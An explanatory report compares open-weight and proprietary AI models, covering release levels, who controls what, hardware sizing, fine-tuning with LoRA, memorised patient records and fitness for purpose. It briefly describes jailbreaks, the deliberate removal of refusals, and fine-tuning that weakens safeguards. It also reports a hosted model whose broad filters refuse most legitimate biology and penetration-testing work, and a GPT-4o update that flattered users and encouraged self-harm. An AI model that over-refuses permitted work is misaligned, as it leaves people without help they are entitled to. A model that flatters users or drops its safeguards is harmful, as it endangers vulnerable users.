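# Governing open-weight and proprietary AI models: misuse, fitness for purpose, and whether one framework suits both

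## Open-weight and proprietary models, and who controls what

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. A proprietary model, which many writers call closed or commercial, stays on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Both kinds answer questions, write software and use other programs to work through long tasks, and some companies release both. The two differ in who holds the file containing the model's weights.

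### Weights, training and safeguards

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. When someone types a question into a language model, a program converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The program is short compared with the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on their values.

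Developers find those values by training. The training software takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next piece, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fit on a portable hard drive. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, recorded their size on the day they were released as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes.

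Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes in its own format, or a university might improve a model's command of a minority language. Developers also fine-tune their own models, partly to make them refuse dangerous requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change what the model refuses.

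A company that hosts a model has safeguards beyond the model's trained behaviour. It can run separate filters on requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do this because every request passes through its servers, whether customers use a chat application or an API, the interface by which software sends requests. A downloaded model comes with only its trained behaviour. Its developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off.

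### Open-weight is not open source

Newspapers and companies often call downloadable models "open source". Few of them qualify. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. They must also receive what they would need to modify it properly:

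- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition lets developers withhold raw data they cannot share, such as private or copyrighted documents, but it requires a full description of where that data came from and how they selected and processed it.

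Most releases fail the data requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. Mozilla also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

Licences are the other obstacle. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone download, fine-tune and sell copies of the model free of charge. But a business that offers customers access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. Very large consumer products must display the model's name. A bank that uses K3 only internally faces neither condition. Terms like these conflict with the freedom to use a system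 for any purpose, and Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

For misuse the difference matters little, because the weights alone are enough to run a model, fine-tune it or strip out its refusals. It matters more to someone trying to judge a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that tracing a bias to its origin requires the training data, and so does checking whether a model had already seen the questions in the test that it passed. (Statutes draw the line in places of their own.)

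### From internal use to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have mostly refined this range. At the closed end, a developer keeps a model for internal use, and outsiders may not know that it exists. At the next level, the developer hosts the model and offers access through a single application, such as the image generator Midjourney. At the third, an API lets customers build the model into their own products. Some APIs also let them fine-tune it, though on the developer's machines and by the developer's methods. The last three levels let users download the model. The developer may release only the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. It may release the weights, code and data under a licence that restricts some uses, as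 with BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration. At the fully open end, it releases everything without restrictions on use.

Solaiman also counts staged release as a level, but it is a way of moving along the range, pausing for checks before each step. Gated download, where the developer gives the weights only to applicants it has vetted, is harder to place. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends such programmes for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, and compares them to the biomedical archives that release genetic data only to credentialed researchers. But an approved user can pass the file on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights were soon circulating publicly. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, though she thinks it is useful as a barrier.

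Being allowed to download a model is also different from being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes this distinction, treating access as a matter of resources, usability and usefulness as well as availability. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the effects of holding models back. Few hospitals or law firms own that much hardware. By contrast, Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. What "open weights" allow people to do therefore depends a good deal on the size of the model.

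Those without the hardware can rent it. When Willison wrote on the day of K3's release, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. So people often use an open-weight model over an API, as they would a proprietary one, but the company running it may not be the one that made it.

### Who can do what

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the publication of weights as the critical boundary on this range. Before publication, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things to a copy that someone else holds. Kapoor and colleagues describe this change through five properties of open models: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to rescind access and little ability to monitor use. The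 table translates these properties into specific powers and shows who has each one. Outside hosting has its own column because control there differs from control over a private copy.

| Power | Proprietary model, through the developer's app or API | Open-weight model, through an outside host | Open-weight model, on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See usage | Developer | Host; the developer only if the host cooperates | User only |
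| Refuse a user | Developer | Host, but the user can try another host or download the weights | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Add a filter | Developer; customers can add their own on top | Host; customers can add their own on top | User, who can also remove it |
| Fix a flaw | Developer, for all customers at once | Developer or others can publish a fix; the host decides whether to adopt it | Developer or others can publish a fix; the user decides whether to install it |
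| Withdraw the model | Developer, even from customers who want to keep it | Host can end its own service; other copies remain | Nobody but the user |
| Inspect the model | Developer and any auditors it admits; customers see only inputs and outputs | Anyone, by downloading the weights | Anyone, by downloading the weights |
| Modify the model | Developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Host; anyone else by downloading the weights | User |
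| Keep data on site | Nobody outside the developer: requests go to its servers | Nobody outside the host: requests go to its servers | User |

A gated download follows the last column, except that the developer can reject an applicant before handing over the file. The developer of a model used only internally keeps every power.

The last column shows the gains and losses most clearly, since both arise because no outside company handles the requests. The user's data can stay on site, but no outside company can notice that a request concerns a nerve agent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, says the developer gives up monitoring, rate limits, detection of unusual activity, revocation, updates, investigation and discontinuation. It also counts private deployment, independent auditing and less dependence on a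 few providers among the real benefits of open weights.

Several parties share control of an open-weight model in use. In his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, describes open weights as "unbundling" control. One organisation trains the model, a site such as Hugging Face distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder decides what data and tools it can reach and which of its actions need human approval. With a hosted proprietary model, one company typically keeps the weights, sets the terms of access and decides when to update. Product builders who use that company's API still choose the permissions in their own products.

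### Why release runs in one direction

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and released the largest of its four sizes 264 days later. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Once the weights are public, nobody can close the model again. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

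Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to be downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch.

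*Beyond the Binary* concludes that legal protections such as licence terms offer little practical security once weights are public. It cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in military applications that Meta's licence prohibited. A developer may have a good claim in court against a company it can identify, but it has very little recourse against an anonymous user.

This asymmetry gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait. Suppose it cannot tell whether a new model would help someone make a weapon. It can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later if tests are reassuring, though it will have lost some time. If it publishes the weights immediately and tests then show that the model is dangerous, it cannot recall them. The argument is sound, but how strong it is depends on how likely and how serious the danger is, and on whether waiting prevents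 it. Delay hinders researchers and businesses that need the weights, and it protects little if an equally capable model is already available for download.

Releasing a closed model is not fully reversible either, because its weights can leak or be stolen. Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked twelve days after the service began. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

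Permanence also benefits users, a point that discussions of misuse tend to overlook. A company whose product runs on downloaded weights can keep using the same model for as long as it likes. Developers of proprietary models regularly retire theirs, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that this has made published scientific results harder to reproduce.

### Who makes the leading models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the best-known proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary and open-weight models using an index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, at a level a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models. Chinese developers are especially prominent among makers of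 open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Moonshot had a practical motive for giving away a model as expensive as K3. Demand so exceeded the company's computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve itself.

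### The claims in dispute

People who compare open-weight and proprietary models commonly say that open weights suit private data but are more exposed to abuse. The privacy claim is based on local use, which Kapoor and colleagues consider particularly important in healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules may limit what an organisation can send to a third party. In practice, it depends on whether the organisation can run and secure the model itself. The abuse claim is based on the loss of monitoring and the ease of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or inner workings, for example to remove its refusals. It is still unclear how much harm results, and how much of it people could have done anyway with other tools.

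The corresponding claim about proprietary models is that they are robust against abuse but may not be fit for a given purpose. Their robustness is a matter of degree, since users can sometimes get past a hosted model's safeguards with a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, without access to the weights. Fitness for purpose means how well a model and its terms of supply meet the needs of a particular use. A capable model can be unfit because it refuses legitimate work, its provider stores data in the wrong country, or the provider may withdraw it. Open weights do not guarantee fitness either. Moonshot AI's licence, for example, expressly disclaims any warranty of it.

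The remaining dispute is over whether one framework should govern both open-weight and proprietary models. Bengio and colleagues describe opposing proposals, including stricter testing before release for some open-weight models and exemptions from reporting duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Buytaert argues on dri.es for separate duties on developers, distributors, product builders and users, each according to what they control. A law could combine Amodei's capability-based tests with Buytaert's duties, which fall on those who can still prevent the harm. The harder disagreement is over what a developer should have to show before it publishes weights that it can never take back.

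## Adapting an open-weight model to private data

Suppose a hospital wants software that turns recorded consultations into notes in the hospital's own format, without the recordings leaving its network. It can download an open-weight model, train it further on past notes and run it on its own machines. Most of the work is choosing a model the hospital can run, preparing the records, testing the trained model and maintaining the system without a vendor.

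### Choosing a model the hardware can hold

The first limit is memory, because a model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the multiplications. The memory needed in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 120 billion weights at 4 bits each needs about 60 gigabytes, and one with 2.8 trillion needs about 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits, a common format for training, both figures would be four times as large. Storing the weights in fewer bits, known as quantisation, makes them somewhat less precise.

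Real files are somewhat larger, because developers keep part of the model at higher precision. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights and stores most of them at 4.25 bits, for a total of 65 gigabytes. It fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPU maker AMD (2026) describes a similar mix in Kimi K3, which makes its file 1.56 terabytes instead of 1.4.

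Kimi K3 also shows why a model can need relatively little computation but a lot of memory. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, known as experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each piece of text, so about 103 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. The operator still has to keep all the experts loaded because the next piece of text may need different ones.

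The table also includes model sizes from two papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models released with their training data and code. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers mid-sized models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Number of weights | Bits per weight | Size | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | about 16 | 2.2 GB | An ordinary laptop |
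| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | mostly 4.25 | 14 GB | A computer with 16 GB of memory |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 8 | 31 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 16 | 56 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | mostly 4.25 | 65 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion | about 16 | 758 GB | Ten 80 GB GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | mostly 4 | 1,560 GB | Eight GPUs of about 309 GB each |

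These figures cover only the weights. Each conversation takes more memory while it lasts, especially a long one. AMD loaded Kimi K3 onto eight of its GPUs and calculated that a single conversation of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) would add about 15 gigabytes to each GPU's memory use. AMD wanted to show that the model would start and answer correctly, and it disclaimed any findings about speed. Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 accelerators is probably a better guide for anyone serving many users.

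A small law firm with one good server can host gpt-oss-120b or a 27-billion-weight model. Kimi K3 is realistic for a large company, a government, a well-equipped university or a cloud host. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, which widens the gap between small and large organisations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The paper makes this point about criminals, but hospitals face the same barrier.

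Licences also affect how organisations can use adapted models. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has revenue conditions that also cover fine-tuned versions. It exempts internal use only if the model's outputs do not reach third parties. A law firm that sends clients documents drafted with K3 should therefore read the other conditions, even if most firms would fall below the revenue thresholds.

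An organisation that needs to know what data a model was trained on has fewer models to choose from. One of them, K2-Horizon, came out after Mozilla's survey of open releases and has 21.6 terabytes of training data available for inspection.

### Whether to fine-tune at all

The hospital may not need to train anything. Google Cloud, which sells fine-tuning, tells its customers to start by improving the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. A page describing the hospital's note format, with two or three examples, might be enough.

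If the model lacks facts, the usual remedy is retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the weights unchanged. A program splits the hospital's documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a doctor asks a question, the program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the request, so that the model can use them in its answer.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in advance and so affects every request, which makes it better suited to teaching consistent behaviour than facts. Google recommends it for strict output formats, classification and a specialised style or tone. But the hospital's drug protocols belong in the index. When a protocol changes, an administrator replaces the document and the next answer uses the new version. The program can also show the doctor which passage it found, and can search only the files that the doctor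 has permission to read. A fine-tuned model allows none of this because what it learned from a document is spread across its weights.

Retrieval has its own limits. The search may return the wrong passage, and long passages make each request slower and more expensive. Amazon Web Services, which sells fine-tuning, claims in *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* that retrieval and prompting do not give a model "native understanding" of a business. The phrase is vague, but some users do report that these methods fall short. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters says that fine-tuning produced a consistent personality when a prompt and retrieval could not. Many systems use a fine-tuned model for the form of the answer and retrieval for its content.

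### Preparing the records

For supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, the hospital needs pairs of inputs and desired answers. Here, each input is a consultation transcript and each answer is the note that a doctor wrote and signed. The usual format is a text file with one pair per line. Google Cloud's guide to its own models, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google also advises customers to check where the model goes wrong before adding more examples, and to value quality over quantity.

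The hard part of training on real records is their quality. Doctors copy old text forward, leave fields empty and write in different styles, and a model trained on such notes will learn to do the same. The training examples should also resemble the input the system will receive in use. If the hospital trains the model on tidy transcripts typed by a secretary and then gives it raw output from speech recognition, the results will probably be worse than they were in testing.

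Document length can also be an obstacle. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that tunes open-weight models on Google's machines and limits most of them to 8,192 tokens per example. A consultation and its note will often fit within that limit, but a law firm would have to split a long contract into sections.

Other methods need different data. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Google says dozens to a few hundred prompts are often enough for reinforcement fine-tuning. The method is better suited to output that a program can check, such as a database query, than to a clinical note.

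Before training, the hospital should remove names, addresses and other identifiers that the task does not need. It should also set aside some records for testing, keeping all of each patient's records in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model may score well because it memorized details of the same patients during training.

### Low-rank adaptation

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. At each step the program multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix W and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

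W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The person running the training chooses r, which is called the rank. Because r is small, A and B contain far fewer numbers than W.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the matrices A and B each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights. LoRA therefore trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the original count, and this share is proportional to the rank.

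When the model runs, A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, B expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the program adds the result to Wx. The whole correction has to pass through those 16 numbers, which limits how much it can change. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, describes the usual starting point as small random values in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training adjusts only A and B. Afterwards the hospital can permanently add BA to W, so that the adapted model takes no more computation to run than the original. It can also keep A and B as a separate small file, called an adapter, and use different adapters for cardiology and radiology on top of one shared model.

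*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it cut the number of trained weights in the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and GPU memory use by a factor of three. Memory use falls less because the original weights, though unchanged, must stay in memory during training. LoRA saves memory because training software keeps extra values only for the weights it adjusts.

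Whether LoRA loses any quality compared with full fine-tuning depends on how people set it up. *LoRA* found results as good or better on the four models it tested. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 2025 finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured adapter matches full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, adapters work better on all the weight matrices than on only those in attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, and a higher rank does not make up the difference. Older projects often adapted only the attention matrices. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), for instance, trained a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model with rank-8 adapters on the attention blocks.

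Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, trained adapters of several ranks to write clinical notes, a task close to the hospital's. It used up to 30,000 examples, each with roughly 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At rank 8 and above, the adapters did as well as full fine-tuning throughout. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, apparently because they had run out of capacity. A hospital with a few thousand good notes is therefore unlikely to need full fine-tuning for this kind of task, though Baseten has a commercial interest in people tuning models.

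Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Two models can therefore perform equally well on the task they were trained for but differently on others. If staff will use the model for anything besides note-writing, the hospital should test it on that work too.

### How open models compare in medicine, law and less-resourced languages

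The hospital's best test is to compare several systems on its own held-out records: the original model with a good prompt, the same model with retrieval, the fine-tuned version and a proprietary model. Doctors should grade the notes without knowing which system wrote them. If privacy rules keep real records away from the proprietary model, invented consultations can replace them. Published scores are a poor substitute for this test, but they show where an organisation would start.

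OpenAI tested its open-weight and proprietary models on HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6, nearly as high as the proprietary o3 and well ahead of GPT-4o and o4-mini. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5. On a harder subset, the larger model scored 30.0 and the smaller one 10.8, so a clinic that chooses the smaller model because it fits on a laptop gets much worse performance on difficult cases. OpenAI says neither open-weight model is intended for diagnosing or treating disease.

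The language results are less encouraging. OpenAI also used a set of exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. All scores in the table are at high reasoning effort.

| Language | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 85.9 | 91.1 | 5.2 |
| French | 84.6 | 90.6 | 6.0 |
| Hindi | 82.2 | 89.8 | 7.6 |
| Swahili | 72.3 | 86.0 | 13.7 |
| Yoruba | 62.4 | 78.0 | 15.6 |

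Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning for low-resource languages among the benefits of open weights, arguing that proprietary developers may not prioritize those languages. On this test, though, the proprietary model's lead was largest in those languages. Fine-tuning on local text might close the gap, but the gap is large in Yoruba, and good training text is scarcer in Yoruba than in French.

*Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies Moonshot AI's model, reports scores from July 2026 on two legal tests. On Harvey Lab-AA, a test of legal work run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 met 94.6% of the grading criteria, compared with 93.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 87.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Legal Research Bench, run by Vals AI, Kimi K3 scored 44.2, below Fable 5 at 49.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.1. A law firm would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how Kimi K3 compares depending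 on which test it read. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

These scores are all for models as released, with no training on private records. Baseten did train on a clinical task, but it compared tuning methods with one another and included no proprietary model. The results therefore support only the claim that some open-weight models start close to proprietary ones in medicine and law. They don't show how much training on an organisation's own records would add. Kimi K3 is the model near the frontier, but the models most organisations can afford to tune are, with a few exceptions such as gpt-oss-120b, at most a hundredth its size.

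Extra training is also not always worthwhile. Google offers distillation, in which a small model learns from answers written by a larger one, and warns that the gains are smaller when the small model already performs nearly as well as the larger one. A hospital would presumably also gain less from extra training if its base model already writes acceptable notes from a good prompt.

### Private records in the weights

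A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some had appeared in only one training document. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

GPT-2 was trained on public web pages. Memorisation can do more harm when a model is fine-tuned on medical notes, because the records are confidential. It is also more likely in some ways, because the dataset is small and training usually goes through it several times. A user who types the opening of an unusual case history might get the rest of a real patient's note.

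Keeping the model on site prevents an outside company from seeing the records, but anyone inside the hospital who can use the model may still be able to draw out notes they have no right to read. The hospital should treat the adapter file and any intermediate copies as it treats the records themselves. Google's service for open models saves up to ten such copies during a single training run.

Removing identifiers, removing duplicate records and stopping training early all reduce the risk. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the weights and adds random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The hospital can also attack its own model before release, by prompting it with the first lines of training notes and checking whether it reproduces the rest.

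Fine-tuning also makes deletion harder. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can remove their record from a retrieval index in seconds. To remove it from a fine-tuned model with any certainty, the hospital has to delete the record from the dataset and train again from the original weights. LoRA makes retraining affordable, provided the hospital has kept the dataset well organized.

### Refusals that weaken by accident

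Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safeguards unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Llama 2 model and, through OpenAI's API, the proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a handful of harmful examples did the most damage, but training on ordinary, widely used instruction datasets also made both models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The risk therefore applies to proprietary models that can be fine-tuned as well as open-weight ones.

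A likely explanation is that the behaviours overlap in the weights. A dataset of helpful answers contains no refusals, so nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse, and the adjustments that make it more compliant about clinical notes can make it more compliant about everything else. Tse and colleagues still count this among the accident risks of open-weight models in 2026, and consider current infrastructure inadequate for dealing with it. (People also strip out refusals on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

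How much weakened refusals matter depends on who can reach the model. If the hospital's software accepts only transcripts and only doctors use it, a weaker refusal to explain how to make a poison changes little. It matters more in a public chatbot built on the same weights, particularly if people in distress may write to it. A sensible precaution, which takes little effort, is to give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after each training run and compare the answers. The set should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose, because training can also make a model refuse too much.

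### Running and updating the system

OpenAI says that developers and companies using gpt-oss will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its API. For the hospital, that means controlling who can log in, keeping logs for investigators without creating a second store of exposed patient data, and assigning someone to read the logs. It also has to patch any security holes in the software that serves the model. Some laws also place duties on organisations that modify a model.

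The organisation also has to decide whether to adopt the developer's fixes to the model itself. Its adapter BA is a correction to one particular W and may not work with new weights, so the hospital has to train again and repeat its tests if it adopts them. The records, the test set and the training settings are therefore worth more to it in the long run than the adapter.

An organisation can rent a hosted model instead of buying hardware, but the host may stop offering it. In July 2026, Google announced in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) that it would retire sixteen hosted open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, three months later. Customers can move the same weights to another host, but they have to do so before the retirement date. Renting is also not always cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and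 Kimi K3* (2026) says that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute, and lists prices of 3 dollars for input and 15 dollars for output, presumably per million tokens, the usual unit.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

Fine-tuning does not require open weights, since some developers of proprietary models offer it through their APIs. The customer uploads examples, needs no GPUs and never receives the weights. This is by far the easiest route for an organisation without technical staff, but the options available have narrowed.

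OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026 it has accepted only organisations that had fine-tuned before, and from 6 January 2027 they too will be unable to start new training jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity will get little more than a week of ordinary use from it. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

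Amazon's Bedrock service still offers fine-tuning, but for few leading proprietary models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's open-weight Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

Google offers more, letting customers tune Gemini models with supervised, preference or reinforcement methods, and the examples in its instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash. But support has had gaps. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production faced its retirement in June 2026, while Google had not yet opened any successor to fine-tuning. A customer in that position can keep its training examples but has no successor model to tune with them.

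A contract can limit how long a provider keeps uploaded requests and training files, and can forbid it to train its own models on them. Such terms may satisfy a hospital's lawyers, but they rely on the provider keeping its promise, whereas with local hosting the hospital never hands over the records. Deleting the uploaded files also does not remove anything the tuned model has memorised. A customer also needs to check where the records will be processed. Amazon lists only regions in the United States. Google lets a customer choose the region for a Gemini tuning job and encrypt it with the customer's own key. For open models, Google recommends a global setting that sends the job to any supported region with spare capacity, so a European hospital would have to select the Netherlands itself.

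The same cloud companies also tune open-weight models, which gives organisations a middle course. In February 2026 AWS extended reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock to gpt-oss and Qwen models. It later added gpt-oss-120b and eleven other models to those that customers can tune on SageMaker AI without managing servers (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Google's service covers more than twenty models, though not Kimi K3, and saves the tuned weights to the customer's own storage, from which the customer can export them. The hospital's records still pass through the cloud company's machines during training, but the hospital can then run the tuned model on its own hardware.

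## When a proprietary model does not suit the purpose

A customer of a hosted model avoids buying hardware but has to follow the provider's decisions about what the model will answer, which uses are allowed, how long records are kept and when the model changes. Most customers can accept those decisions, but cases from 2025 and 2026 show how they can conflict with a particular customer's needs, once with less than five hours' warning.

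### Six criteria

Fitness for purpose concerns one use at a time. A model can be fit for drafting a hospital's press releases and unfit for summarising its patients' records. For a general model, a buyer needs to check six things:

- performance on the actual task, measured on the buyer's own material and counting refusals as failures;
- permitted use, meaning whether the provider's terms or the licence allow the purpose;
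- data handling, which covers where requests go, who can read them and how long anyone keeps them;
- stability, or whether the model in use next year will be the one the buyer tested;
- availability, including how much notice the buyer would get before losing access;
- cost, with staff, hardware and repeated testing included.

Benchmarks mainly measure performance. The other criteria depend on contracts, courts and governments, and a bad enough result on any one of them can rule out a model no matter how well it performs.

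### Refusals that block legitimate work

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

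According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its filters to stop many requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic chose broad filters over holding the model back for weeks or months, which gave customers outside biology the model sooner but left biologists unable to use it for most questions in their field.

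In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filters and reported about 85% fewer fallbacks to the weaker model in its own tests. Patients can now ask about lab results, and doctors get more help with clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Security firms have had a similar experience. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a version, since succeeded by Fable 5.2, whose security filters interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but it still hands off requests for the core work of penetration-testing firms, which is attacking the systems of clients who pay them to do so and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

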